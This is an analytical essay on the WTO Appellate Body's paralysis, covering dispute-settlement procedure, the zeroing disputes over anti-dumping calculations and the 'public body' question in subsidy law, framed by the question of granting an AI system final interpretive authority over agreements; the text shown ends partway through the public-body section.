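# The paralysis of the WTO Appellate Body and what it implies for giving an AI system the final word on agreements

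## How WTO disputes are decided and who may interpret the agreements

The World Trade Organization (WTO), based in Geneva, has more than 160 members, nearly all of them states. Their governments negotiate common trade rules there and bring it their disputes over those rules. From 1995 to 2019, the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people who heard appeals on points of law, had the final word in these disputes. Since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal, because the United States refuses to agree to new appointments. The United States refused for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

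American officials accuse the Appellate Body of making rules that governments never accepted. States could accuse any interpreter of the same thing if they cannot in practice correct its readings, including an AI system with authority to settle what a treaty means. The Appellate Body's authority came more from how several procedural rules worked together than from any single grant of power.

### The course of a dispute

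Suppose one country puts an extra duty on imported steel, and a country that exports steel thinks the duty breaks a WTO agreement. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), which came into force with the organisation in 1995, sets out the steps the exporting country can take.

The exporting country begins by requesting confidential consultations with the importing country's government, which has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start talking. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the exporting country may ask for a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case and write a report. Citizens of the two countries may not serve on the panel unless both sides agree. The WTO's secretariat proposes panellists, and if the two sides cannot agree on them within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose. A government therefore cannot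 block a case by refusing to talk or by rejecting every panellist.

The panel has about six months to finish its report. It shows both sides a draft, takes their comments and then circulates the report to all members. The report has no legal force until the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), the meeting of all WTO members, adopts it. The DSB must do so within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree unanimously to reject the report. An appeal went to three of the seven Appellate Body members, who could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. The DSB then had 30 days to adopt the Appellate Body's report, and the parties had to accept it "unconditionally". Under Article 16.4 the DSB cannot consider a panel report while an appeal is pending, which was not a problem while the Appellate Body could still hear appeals.

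If the exporter wins, the ruling contains a recommendation that the importer bring its duty into line with the agreement. The importer has 30 days to tell the DSB what it intends to do, and then a "reasonable period of time" to do it. If the parties cannot agree on that period, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline. If they disagree about whether the importer has complied, a panel decides, the original one if possible.

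A country that still does not comply must negotiate compensation. If that fails, the winner may ask the DSB for permission to retaliate, which usually means raising its own tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation has to match the harm, and an arbitrator checks the amount if the loser disputes it. It should begin in the same sector as the violation, but the winner can turn to other sectors, or to another agreement, if staying in the same one would be impracticable or ineffective. Retaliation must stop once the offending measure is removed. The WTO cannot repeal a national duty itself, so it relies on the prospect of trade losses to get countries to comply.

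### From the loser's veto to reverse consensus

The WTO's dispute system grew out of the one under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress by Hart and Murrill (2021), recounts that governments failed to set up a full trade organisation after the Second World War and instead applied GATT, a treaty, from 1948. GATT also had panels, but its members adopted panel reports by consensus, which exists only if no member present formally objects. The losing state could therefore veto the ruling against it.

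Losing governments used this veto less than one might expect. According to Rubini (2021), GATT members adopted about 80 per cent of panel reports. That figure probably overstates how well the old system worked. Lamp (2025) notes in *Arrested norm development* that governments sometimes kept reports that would have been vetoed off the agenda, and a government that expected a veto had less reason to bring a case. By the 1980s, on Lamp's account, vetoes were making the system increasingly dysfunctional.

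In a 1988 paper, written while governments were negotiating new dispute rules, the European Economic Community conceded that it was illogical for a losing party to be "both judge and jury in its own case". But the Community considered it "equally illogical" to deny a state the right to block a legal interpretation, since the state might then find itself under obligations it had never accepted. A panel report settles a dispute between two countries and also interprets the rule for all the others. The veto obstructed the settlement of disputes, but it also protected governments from interpretations they had not accepted.

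One proposal, "consensus minus two", would have kept part of the protection by letting all members except the two disputants decide whether to adopt a report. The proposal came close to adoption in the early 1980s. Sceptics feared that a losing state would get an ally to veto the report. Australia's delegate added that excluding every government with a stake in the case would leave the decision to those who knew least about it.

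The negotiators went further and reversed the rule. Under reverse consensus, the DSB adopts a report unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies when the DSB sets up a panel or authorises retaliation. In exchange for losing the veto, governments got the right to appeal. Lamp, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Michael Trebilcock, says the trade system moved from one "corner solution" to the opposite one, from a veto for the loser to a veto for the winner.

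### The limits on the tribunal

The negotiators made the adoption of rulings nearly automatic, so they tried to limit what the people writing them could do. Under Article 3.2 of the DSU, the system serves to "clarify" existing provisions, using the customary international rules for interpreting treaties, and rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" of members. Article 19.2 repeats the prohibition for panels and the Appellate Body by name. Article 17.6 limits appeals to issues of law and the panel's legal interpretations, so the panel's findings of fact cannot be appealed. An appeal should take 60 days and under Article 17.5 may "in no case" take more than 90. Article 17.2 gives Appellate Body members four-year terms, which the DSB can renew once.

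The DSU has no penalty for exceeding any of these limits, and no outside body was responsible for enforcing them. A government that thought the Appellate Body had reviewed a fact or added an obligation could complain in the DSB, where its complaint had no legal effect, or argue the point in a later appeal, which the Appellate Body itself would decide.

A ruling formally binds only the two sides in the dispute, but its reach was wider in practice because the Appellate Body expected panels to follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, objects to this practice in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It argues that the Appellate Body had taken over an authority that the members had expressly kept for themselves.

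### The power that members kept and never used

Article IX:2 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council "the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations" of the WTO agreements. Ministers of all members meet in the Ministerial Conference at least every two years, and the General Council acts for it in between. Lawyers call an interpretation adopted this way authoritative. For the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, the council in charge of the agreement must first make a recommendation. An interpretation passes only if three quarters of all members vote for it, so with the 164 members of 2021 a proposal would have needed 123 votes, and an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against.

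Members have never adopted an authoritative interpretation. Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), in *The Authoritative Interpretation Under Article IX:2*, found the power unused after a decade, and Lamp found it still unused after three. Lamp counts only two formal proposals, from the European Communities (the forerunner of the European Union) and from Korea, and neither responded to a ruling by the tribunal. The United States has since proposed an interpretation of the agreements' security exceptions. As Naidu (2026) describes it in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, an adjudicator would note that a state had invoked the exception but would not review the claim. Naidu lists it among the proposals before members in July 2026. A General Council meeting that October ended with no decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

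The European request, made in January 1999, concerned a plain defect in the DSU. Under Article 22.6, the DSB authorises retaliation within 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out, but Article 21.5 gives a panel up to 90 days to decide whether the loser has complied. The winner must therefore request retaliation before the panel rules, when the loser may already have complied, or miss the deadline. The Europeans were ready to force a vote, but the United States blocked them, arguing that they were really asking for an amendment. The objection had some basis in the text, since members may not use Article IX:2 in a way that would undermine the separate rules on amendment, and amending the DSU requires consensus.

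Members left the power unused partly because correcting a tribunal's reading became much harder under the WTO than it had been under GATT. Lamp points out that a GATT member could single-handedly block a reading it disliked when the report came up for adoption, without proposing an alternative. A WTO member has to start a separate procedure, draft a replacement reading, and win over three quarters of the membership. In practice it has to win over everyone, because the WTO has never taken any decision by a contested vote.

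Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, told Lamp that the United States and some allies feared developing countries would use their numbers to undo the agreements, and so wrote the provisions on interpretation "to ensure they would not be usable". Stoler was speaking decades later, but the drafts support his account. The December 1991 text gave members a simple power to interpret the agreements and made majority voting the normal way to decide. Negotiators added the three-quarters threshold, the recommendation from a council and the bar on disguised amendments later. The United States therefore helped create the obstacles to correcting the tribunal's rulings that it would later complain about more than any other member.

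The other part of the answer is how trade negotiators bargain. They expect concessions in return for anything they give up, and a ruling changes who has to make them. The states that gain from a new reading can keep it without offering anything, while the state that loses must offer fresh concessions to regain a right it believes it secured years ago. According to Lamp, American officials refused on principle to make concessions twice for the same right. The Europeans were comfortable with judges developing the law and saw no reason to make any concessions. Lamp draws this mostly from one long quarrel over zeroing, a method of calculating import duties, so it may not explain every ruling that members let stand.

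Members also had a less formal way to steer the tribunal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whoever interprets a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. In 2012, in a case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body treated a decision by the WTO's committee on technical standards as an agreement of this kind. Most governments reacted badly, and the United States declared itself "disturbed". Delegates had thought of committee papers as practical advice without legal weight. They now began to negotiate each one as if it were a treaty, and the tribunal ended up with less guidance than before. A working group of anti-dumping officials gave up writing recommendations and held its last meeting in October 2015. In 2018 the committee on food safety could not adopt a catalogue whose contents everyone had approved, because members disagreed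 over whether it needed a legal disclaimer.

WTO members have been able to correct how the rules are read by agreeing on what they mean, but this took rare circumstances and strong political pressure. In 2001, after a long campaign over access to medicines, ministers adopted a declaration on how to read the intellectual property agreement where public health is at stake. The declaration fell short of an authoritative interpretation only because no council had recommended it.

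### One state could stop the tribunal, and hardly any group could correct it

Under Article 17.2 of the DSU, the DSB appoints the members of the Appellate Body. The DSB decides by ordinary consensus unless the DSU provides for reverse consensus, as it does for adopting rulings. One objection is therefore enough to keep a seat empty or deny a sitting member a second term.

| Decision | What it takes | What one objecting state can do |
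|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel | Goes ahead unless all agree to stop it | Delay it by one meeting |
| Adopt a report | Goes ahead unless all agree to reject it | Record its objections; a party can also appeal a panel report |
| Authorise retaliation | Goes ahead unless all agree to refuse it | If it is the target, ask for arbitration on the amount |
| Adopt an authoritative interpretation | Three quarters of all members; in practice, consensus | In law, nothing alone; in practice, block it |
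| Amend the DSU | Consensus | Block it |
| Appoint or reappoint an Appellate Body member | Consensus | Block it |

A government that disliked the tribunal's readings could therefore do almost nothing to change them, but it could easily shut the tribunal down. The Appellate Body had final interpretive authority, which here means the power to settle what an agreement means when no other body can, in practice, correct the reading. It kept that power only as long as every member continued to consent to the tribunal's existence.

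Under the DSU, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but there is no procedure for cases where members fail to agree on anyone. Pan (2025) argues that the General Council could lawfully fill the seats by majority vote, since the WTO Agreement should be read in a way that lets the organisation function. The agreement makes voting the fallback when consensus fails, but a footnote excludes the General Council when it sits as the DSB, which is the body that makes the appointments. Even if Pan is right about the law, members would have to break their habit of never outvoting one another, and do so against the United States.

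The United States had looked for an option between correcting the Appellate Body's rulings and shutting it down. From 2002, the United States and Chile proposed letting the two parties to a dispute jointly delete passages from a report, or letting the DSB adopt only part of a report. Other governments reasonably feared that a powerful loser would pressure a weaker winner into deleting reasoning the loser disliked. They also saw little risk in refusing. A former American official told Lamp that nobody took seriously the idea that the United States might walk away.

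### Why the agreements leave questions open

The rules on who may interpret the agreements matter largely because treaties do not answer every question that comes up under them. Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts. More than a hundred governments negotiated the WTO agreements, and they left some gaps because covering each extra contingency would have required more time and concessions, and most contingencies never happen. Other gaps exist because nobody foresaw the events. The drafters who wrote that Appellate Body vacancies shall be filled apparently did not imagine that a member would refuse for years to fill any.

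Some of the ambiguity is deliberate. Two governments that cannot agree on a rule can often agree on a word that each interprets in its own way and presents at home as a success. In the current debate on WTO reform, for example, Naidu reviewed more than a dozen submissions and found that all of them affirmed decision-making by consensus, while a growing number also proposed ways of qualifying or bypassing it. All members could sign a text that merely praised consensus, but whoever had to apply it would face the same disagreement.

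Once such a question reaches a tribunal, it matters whether the tribunal is interpreting the agreement or filling a gap in it. For example, whether the 90-day limit on appeals means working days or calendar days is a matter of interpretation, because it depends on the meaning of words in the text. The DSU has no rule on what should happen to a report that arrives on day 120, so a tribunal that decides this is filling a gap. If the members then decided that late reports are valid only with the parties' consent, whatever the tribunal had held, that would be an override.

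In a real case, interpretation is much harder to tell apart from gap-filling. A lawyer who wants late reports to be void will say that the text settles the matter, since "in no case" must mean something. The opposing lawyer will say that the DSU aims at a "positive solution" to disputes, and that a late ruling is a better solution than none. Both present their answer as interpretation. The customary rules of treaty interpretation favour neither in advance, because they require the reader to consider a treaty's purpose and context as well as its words. During the negotiations, some delegations had already remarked on the "law-creating element" in any choice between possible readings.

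The Appellate Body also could not decline to answer, because Article 17.12 required it to address every legal issue the parties raised on appeal. When the text was silent, it had to treat the silence as either permission or an implied prohibition, and one side could always say that the ruling had changed its rights. Article 3.2 prohibits rulings from adding to or diminishing members' rights and obligations, but applying it requires knowing what those obligations were, which was usually what the parties disputed.

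The United States argues that a state should be free to act where the agreements are silent. In its report, the USTR accuses the tribunal of filling "gaps" with rights and obligations to which the United States had never agreed. On this view, a government is bound only by what it signed. The tribunal's defenders, whose case Hart and Murrill summarise, reply that the texts are often vague and that treaty interpretation is flexible by nature. In 2016 all the living former members of the Appellate Body wrote to the DSB's chair that a government's disagreement with a decision does not necessarily put the decision outside the tribunal's mandate. The defenders' reply is weaker where the words are plain, as they are on the 90-day limit, but stronger on the substance of trade law. There, under the American rule, a state could defeat the purpose of a promise by using a method the drafters had not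 thought to name, and the longest dispute was about such a method.

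## Zeroing: a calculation the anti-dumping rules did not mention

Zeroing is a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, which is usually the price in the company's home market. If the dumped goods injure producers in the importing country, WTO rules let that country charge an extra duty. The duty may not exceed the margin of dumping, which is the gap between the normal value and the export price. Zeroing increases the calculated margin, and sometimes produces a margin even when the exporter's prices, taken together, show no dumping.

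### How the calculation works

Suppose an exporter makes three sales of one unit each, and the normal value is 100 each time.

| Sale | Normal value | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | +10 | +10 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 100 | 120 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 310 | −10 | +10 |

If the authorities add up the differences, they get −10 and find no dumping. If they set the negative difference to zero, they get +10, and the margin is 10/310, or 3.2 per cent. The choice of method can decide the case, because authorities must drop an investigation of an exporter whose margin is below 2 per cent of the export price.

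A duty of 3.2 per cent on sales worth 310 raises 10, the shortfall on the first sale. American officials therefore regard the zeroed figure as the true amount of dumping. Exporters reply that the third buyer paid 20 more than the normal value, and that the authorities treated that sale as if the price had been 100.

Zeroing disadvantages exporters whose prices vary. A company whose export prices average 100 will have a positive dumping margin if it sells some units at 95 and others at 105. According to *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*, a commentary on a dispute over Brazilian orange juice, zeroing is more likely to turn a finding of no dumping into a finding of dumping when prices change because demand shifts.

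The US Department of Commerce used zeroing at two stages. In an original investigation, it sorted the product into models, compared average prices for each, and set to zero any model that sold for more abroad than at home ("model zeroing"). After the investigation, the United States collects only a deposit when goods arrive and fixes the final duty in a yearly review if an interested party asks for one. In these reviews, the department compared each sale with a monthly average normal value and set to zero any sale above it ("simple zeroing"). The European Communities challenged both forms, as *One-Two Punch on Zeroing* recounts.

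### What the text provides

The WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, does not mention zeroing. Article 2.1 defines dumping as the sale of "a product" into another country at less than its normal value. Article 2.4 requires a "fair comparison" between the two prices, and Article 2.4.2 gives authorities three ways to make it:

- **Average to average:** they compare a weighted average normal value with a weighted average of "all comparable export transactions".
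- **Transaction to transaction:** they compare individual home sales with individual export sales.
- **Average to transaction:** they compare an average normal value with individual export sales. They may do this only if export prices differ significantly among buyers, regions or periods, and if they explain why the other two methods cannot deal with the pattern.

The third method addresses targeted dumping, in which an exporter charges low prices in one region, for example, and hides them in the average by charging more elsewhere. Under Article 9.3, the duty may not exceed the margin "as established under Article 2". None of these provisions specifies how an authority should treat a negative difference.

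Under Article 17.6(ii), a special rule for anti-dumping disputes, panels must first apply the customary rules of treaty interpretation. If a provision still "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", they must accept a national measure that rests on one of them. According to USTR, American negotiators understood this rule to keep panels from rewriting the agreement under the guise of interpreting it. USTR later called the clause "key to the acceptance" of the rest of the agreement.

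### From bed linen to washing machines

India brought the first case, against European duties on cotton bed linen. The European Communities argued that some models of bed linen differed too much to be "comparable", and that Article 2.4.2 gave no guidance on how to combine the results for each model. The Appellate Body rejected this in the WTO's *EC – Bed Linen* report (2001), partly because the European Communities had declared at the start of the investigation that all the bed linen was a single product with the same physical characteristics, and so could not later call its models incomparable. It found that by zeroing some models, they had failed to count "all" comparable export transactions in full, and added that such a comparison was not fair.

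The Europeans gave up zeroing after this defeat, as they told the DSB in a 2009 statement reported by Third World Network. They then became one of the main complainants against the United States, which continued zeroing.

| Ruling | Where the authorities used zeroing | The Appellate Body's main ground |
|---|---|---|
| *EC – Bed Linen* (2001) | Average to average, in an investigation | "All comparable export transactions"; a margin belongs to a product |
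| *US – Softwood Lumber V* (2004) | Average to average, in an investigation | "Margins of dumping" read together with "all comparable export transactions" |
| *US – Zeroing (EC)* (2006) | Also in yearly reviews | The margin for the product as a whole caps the duty |
| *US – Zeroing (Japan)* (2007) | Also transaction to transaction | The same, without relying on the word "all" |
| *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)* (2008) | Yearly reviews | Each exporter has one margin |
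| *US – Continued Zeroing* (2009) | Continued use under existing duty orders | The earlier rulings |
| *US – Washing Machines* (2016) | Average to transaction, for targeted dumping | All sales within the pattern count |

USTR argues that the Appellate Body settled on its conclusion and kept changing its reasons for it. In *Softwood Lumber V*, the Appellate Body derived the idea of a margin for the "product as a whole" from the phrase "all comparable export transactions". It declined to rule on the other two methods because the phrase applies only to the first. In later cases it used that idea to prohibit zeroing even where the phrase does not appear. The panel in *US – Zeroing (Japan)* objected that the Appellate Body had given "no explanation of this shift". On appeal, the Appellate Body reinterpreted "all" to mean all the sales within each model, although it had earlier relied on the word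 to require authorities to combine results across models.

The criticism of how the Appellate Body handled the word "all" is fair. USTR's claim that the "product as a whole" idea came from that word is weaker. In the WTO's 2001 *Bed Linen* report, the Appellate Body had already concluded from Article 2.1 that a margin can exist only for the product under investigation "as a whole" before it turned to the word "all". Its conclusion therefore had a narrow basis in the word "all" and a broad one in Article 2.1. In later cases that the narrow basis did not cover, the Appellate Body relied on the broad one.

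The Appellate Body made the argument most fully in *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)* (2008). It reasoned that exporters dump through their prices, so authorities must look at all of an exporter's sales over a period. Several provisions require a single margin for each exporter, including the one on ending cases when the margin is below 2 per cent. Under Article 9.3, that margin is the ceiling for all the duty collected on the exporter's goods. In the three-sale example, the exporter has no positive margin, so the ceiling is zero and an authority that collects 10 on the first sale has collected too much.

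### Silence can support either side

The United States argues that governments never agreed to ban zeroing. Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Nordic countries proposed a ban during the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, and the United States, Canada and the European Communities opposed it. The United States and the European Communities used zeroing before and after the agreement took effect, and Japan did not challenge the American practice until the end of 2004.

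The Appellate Body answered in *Stainless Steel* that the proposals recorded only the positions of some negotiating parties. At the hearing, Japan said the negotiators had left out an express ban because they believed the new text already prohibited zeroing. This explanation fits poorly with Japan's long wait to sue, though governments may delay for many reasons. The history is good evidence that the negotiators had no shared intention to ban zeroing, but weaker evidence that they shared an intention to allow it.

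The Appellate Body drew the opposite conclusion from the silence, pointing out that the drafters said so when they wanted authorities to disregard something. Article 9.4, for example, requires authorities to leave out zero and very small margins when they set a rate for exporters they have not examined. Both sides therefore treated an omission as deliberate, and both relied on an assumption that the provisions on margins do not state. The United States assumed that states may do whatever the agreement does not forbid, while the Appellate Body assumed that authorities must count every sale unless the agreement lets them leave some out.

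The defenders' better argument is that the United States counted the same sales differently for different purposes. Before imposing a duty, an authority must show that dumped imports are injuring domestic producers. Once the Commerce Department found that an exporter was dumping, American authorities counted all imports from that exporter as dumped, including goods sold above normal value. In the example, all three units would count as dumped when the authorities assessed injury, but the third would be left out when the department calculated the duty in a yearly review. The WTO report in *Stainless Steel* treats this as a contradiction, because Article 2.1 defines dumping "for the purpose of this Agreement", and so the same definition applies throughout.

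At the hearing, the United States suggested that "dumping" may have different meanings in different parts of the agreement. The GATT offers some support for this, since its article on dumping uses the plural "products" for injury but the singular "product" for dumping itself. But this is a weak basis for giving two meanings to a term that the drafters defined once. The agreement's silence about zeroing does not explain why a sale should count as dumped when that helps to prove injury but be ignored when it would lower the duty.

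The defenders' argument also has gaps. The phrase "product as a whole" never appears in the agreement, and elsewhere in the GATT "product" can plainly mean a single shipment, as when customs officers value "any imported product". USTR argues that if the word always covered all shipments together, the result would be absurd, because a country could charge more than its promised maximum tariff on some shipments and make up for it by charging less on others.

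The Appellate Body's reading also creates a problem over who pays. Suppose one importer buys the unit at 90 and another buys it at 120. The first importer owes nothing because the other paid a high price. The panel in *Stainless Steel* thought this favoured the wrong importers. The Appellate Body replied that it had ruled only on the maximum total duty, not on how governments collect it, and that they could still assess importers one by one within that maximum. But in this example the maximum is zero, so they could not collect anything from either importer.

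The agreement allows a system that is hard to reconcile with this reading. Under Article 9.4(ii), a country may announce a normal value in advance and charge a duty on each shipment equal to the amount by which its price falls short. Such a country would charge 10 on the first sale and nothing on the others, as the United States does by zeroing. The Appellate Body answered that these charges are only a way of collecting duties, and that an importer can ask for a review if the authorities exceeded the ceiling because they set the normal value wrongly. It did not explain what should happen if the normal value was right and the charges still exceeded the exporter's margin, as they would here.

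### A clause for more than one reading

The Appellate Body never used Article 17.6(ii) to accept zeroing, though the provision might seem suited to a dispute with serious arguments on both sides. Under it, a panel could have accepted zeroing as permissible without deciding that the American reading was the better one, and other countries could have gone on netting their results.

In *Bed Linen*, the Appellate Body called the panel's finding "emphatic and unqualified" and inferred from this that the panel had considered the European reading impermissible. A tribunal's firmness about its own reading is poor evidence that no other reading is permissible. In *Stainless Steel*, the Appellate Body said it had kept the clause in mind, but concluded that the relevant provisions "do not admit of another interpretation" on zeroing.

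One Appellate Body member gave a fuller answer in a concurring opinion in *US – Continued Zeroing*, which the blog post *The End of the Zeroing Debate?* (2009) reproduces. The member called the definition of dumping "inchoate", noted that it does not specify who does the dumping, and accepted that there were "arguments of substance" on both sides. But the two readings contradicted each other, and the member thought the range of permissible meanings could not include both. "One must prevail," the member wrote, adding that "there must be an end to every great debate".

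The need to end the debate is a good reason for a court to stand by its decisions, but it does not show that the losing reading was impermissible. The member's concessions suggest it was permissible. USTR calls the Appellate Body's approach "a simple non sequitur". Article 17.6(ii) matters only when one permissible reading would make a measure lawful and another would make it unlawful. If a conflict with the tribunal's preferred reading is enough to rule out the alternative, the tribunal can never uphold a measure under the clause.

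This is the strongest part of the American case, but it leaves open how a panel should recognise a permissible reading. The customary rules of interpretation are meant to lead to one meaning, and a lawyer can construct a second for almost any sentence. If every arguable reading were permissible, each importing country could set its own ceiling on duties, and American exporters would face foreign methods protected by the same rule. The United States replies that the text was drafted to accommodate different national systems, which supports some variation but does not establish a limit. Arbitrators who stood in for the Appellate Body in a 2022 dispute over frozen fries later gave the clause greater effect.

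### Panels resist, and the Appellate Body asks for "cogent reasons"

Four panels between 2005 and 2007 declined to extend the ban on zeroing as far as the Appellate Body did. USTR stresses that several of the panellists had long experience of anti-dumping work. The panels' resistance makes it harder to argue that the rules allowed only one reading. But the panels accepted that authorities may not use zeroing when they compare averages with averages in an investigation, a practice the United States itself stopped in February 2007. In its announcement *United States Prevails on "Zeroing" Again* (2019), USTR counts a fifth favourable panel and describes these panels as finding that WTO rules do not prohibit zeroing, which is broader than what they found.

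The panel in *Stainless Steel* knew that the Appellate Body had already ruled against simple zeroing in yearly reviews, but it followed the panel reports that the Appellate Body had reversed. Mexico had to appeal to get a ruling that other countries had already won. It asked the Appellate Body to hold that the panel had failed in its duty to assist the DSB under Article 11 of the DSU. Thailand warned that if panels ignored earlier rulings, every dispute would need an appeal, at a cost that developing countries could least afford. Chile supported Mexico on zeroing but argued that panels were expected, not obliged, to follow the Appellate Body.

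The Appellate Body said it was "deeply concerned". It acknowledged that its reports bind only the parties to a dispute, but said that panels are not free to disregard the legal reasoning in them. Because the DSU is meant to provide "security and predictability", it reasoned, an adjudicator should answer the same legal question in the same way unless there are "cogent reasons" not to. It did not define "cogent reasons". Because it had reversed the panel on zeroing, it made no finding on whether the panel had breached its duty.

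USTR argues that panels could ignore the passage on cogent reasons even under the Appellate Body's own approach, because the passage was not needed to decide the case. USTR also cites a 1996 ruling on Japanese alcohol taxes, in which the Appellate Body reasoned that because the members had exclusive authority to interpret the agreements, that authority could not exist elsewhere "by implication or inadvertence". On this view, the Appellate Body claimed a power in 2008 that it had said in 1996 it did not have.

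The change was less abrupt than USTR suggests. In the 1996 ruling, the Appellate Body also held that adopted panel reports create "legitimate expectations" and that later panels should take them into account. In 2004 it described following its earlier conclusions as "what would be expected from panels". The 2008 wording brought this expectation closer to a rule. By USTR's count, the share of panel reports that invoked "cogent reasons" rose from 4 per cent in 2008 to 2013 to 19 per cent in 2014 to 2019. The panel on Brazilian orange juice also followed the Appellate Body on zeroing, largely to preserve stability and predictability, according to *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*.

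Both sides were defending something the system needed. If a government could reargue a lost point against each new complainant, rulings against it would be worth little, and the United States came close to doing this. Prusa and Vermulst, in *United States – Continued Existence and Application of Zeroing Methodology*, count *US – Continued Zeroing* as the eighth Appellate Body report on some aspect of the practice. The European Communities brought that case partly to obtain a ruling that would reach later proceedings under the same duties. Under the American position, such complainants could do little except sue again. However, a rule of precedent also preserves mistakes. The defenders of "cogent reasons" can explain why panels should follow the Appellate Body, but they cannot say who would correct it if it was wrong, because WTO members had no working procedure for doing so.

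### Targeted dumping reopens the question

By 2009 the Appellate Body had still not decided whether authorities could use zeroing against targeted dumping. The United States had an arithmetical argument that they could. Let *N* be the average normal value, *P* the average export price and *Q* the number of units sold. Comparing the averages gives a total difference of *Q*(*N* − *P*). Subtracting each export price from *N* and adding up all the results, including the negative ones, gives the same total. In the example, the average export price is 103.33, so the first method gives three times −3.33, or −10, and the second gives 10 + 0 − 20, also −10. Without zeroing, the special method for targeted dumping would therefore give the same result as the ordinary method, and the drafters would have had no reason to include it.

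The Appellate Body replied that the totals match only if both methods use the same average normal value, and that American rules used monthly averages for one and longer averages for the other. It had also suggested that an authority could apply the special method only to the suspiciously low-priced sales. This would give the method a purpose without zeroing, because high-priced sales elsewhere would no longer offset the low-priced ones.

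In *US – Washing Machines*, the majority adopted that solution and prohibited zeroing within the pattern. One member dissented, in an opinion that *A Defense of Zeroing* (2016) reproduces. Suppose the pattern contains two sales, at 90 and 105, against a normal value of 100. The majority would count 5 of dumping, and the dissenter would count 10. The dissenter argued that netting the two sales would "re-mask" part of the dumping that the method was meant to expose. The dissenter also relied on the French text, which refers to export transactions "taken individually", and considered allowing zeroing here a permissible reading under Article 17.6(ii) and the more defensible one. The majority's position was also hard to reconcile with the Appellate Body's long insistence on the product as a whole. The majority let authorities calculate dumping from only the sales in the pattern, but not from only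 the sales in the pattern that were below normal value.

Canada relied on this ruling when it challenged American duties on softwood lumber. The Commerce Department had used a "differential pricing" method, which compared the average price for each buyer, region and period with the average for all the others. It then combined the significant differences, high and low, into one pattern. In 2019, the WTO panel agreed with the Appellate Body that authorities may not combine buyers, regions and periods in this way, because the result would not form a regular and intelligible sequence. But it held that a pattern may include unusually high prices as well as unusually low ones, and said it "respectfully" disagreed with the Appellate Body where their readings differed. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the panel also found that Article 2.4.2 permits zeroing under the special method.

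The panel took the earlier rulings into account and then worked from the text. *WTO Panel Issues Mixed Decision in Softwood Lumber Dispute* (Ross and Hartmann, 2019) describes the panel as treating those rulings as non-precedential, as Washington had been asking. Canada appealed, and the United States defended the zeroing finding in USTR's *U.S. Appellee Submission* (2019), dated 24 June. The Appellate Body had not ruled when it stopped hearing appeals that December, so the American blockade kept a finding in the United States' favor from taking legal effect.

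## "Public body": when a state-owned firm counts as the state

Unlike zeroing, the term "public body" appears in the WTO agreements. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the Subsidies Agreement) uses it without defining it. The United States and China spent more than a decade disputing whether the term covers China's state-owned banks and steel mills.

A government may charge a countervailing duty on imports to offset a foreign subsidy that injures its own producers. Under Article 1.1 of the Subsidies Agreement, a subsidy usually requires a financial contribution by "a government or any public body" and a benefit to the recipient. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, an uncollected tax or goods supplied to a company. The subsidy must also be specific, which broadly means limited to certain companies, industries or regions.

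Suppose a Chinese pipe maker buys steel from a state-owned mill at 400 a tonne when the market price is 500, and exports the pipe to the United States. If the mill is a public body, the sale is a financial contribution and the 100 saved on each tonne is the benefit. If the mill is a private body, American authorities must also prove, under Article 1.1(a)(1)(iv), that the Chinese government entrusted or directed the mill to supply the steel. This may be hard to prove, because officials can give such instructions in private.

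### Control or authority

In the first case, DS379, China challenged American duties on two kinds of steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The Commerce Department had treated the companies that supplied steel, rubber and petrochemicals as public bodies, mainly because the Chinese government owned most of their shares. In some earlier investigations, the department had also considered who sat on a company's board, who controlled its activities, whether it pursued government policies and whether a statute had created it. China asked for the same test, but the department requested information only about ownership.

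The United States argued that a public body is any entity the government controls. The panel agreed, and considered majority ownership strong and possibly sufficient evidence of control. The WTO Appellate Body (2011) reversed the panel and adopted a definition close to the one China proposed. It held that a public body is an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with ...".

| Entity | If control is the test | If governmental authority is the test |
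|---|---|---|
| Steel mill with a majority state shareholding and no other evidence | Public body | Not shown to be a public body |
| State-owned bank that must follow industrial policy when it lends | Public body | Public body |
| Company with governmental powers under a statute, but outside government control | Not a public body | Public body |
| Private company that the government orders to supply cheap steel | Private body, but the sale still counts | Private body, but the sale still counts |

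### The steps of the argument

Hart and Murrill's comparison of the two reports shows that the panel and the Appellate Body considered mostly the same materials. Both began with dictionaries and found them inconclusive. "Public" can mean belonging to the community, which fits a state-owned company, or authorised by the community, which fits an agency with official powers.

The Appellate Body then considered the structure of Article 1.1(a)(1), which puts "a government or any public body" under the single label "government". The panel had dismissed the label as a drafting shortcut, but the Appellate Body inferred from it that public bodies must share the core features of governments. In an earlier case about Canadian dairy products, it had described the essence of government as the power to regulate, control or supervise people through lawful authority, and it now looked for something similar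 in a public body.

USTR objects that the Appellate Body's definition makes the term "public body" redundant, because an agency with governmental authority is already part of the government. It argues that the drafters could have written "governmental body" or "public agency" if they meant that. The objection would hold if the definition covered only official agencies, but it also covers companies outside the government that have received some governmental authority.

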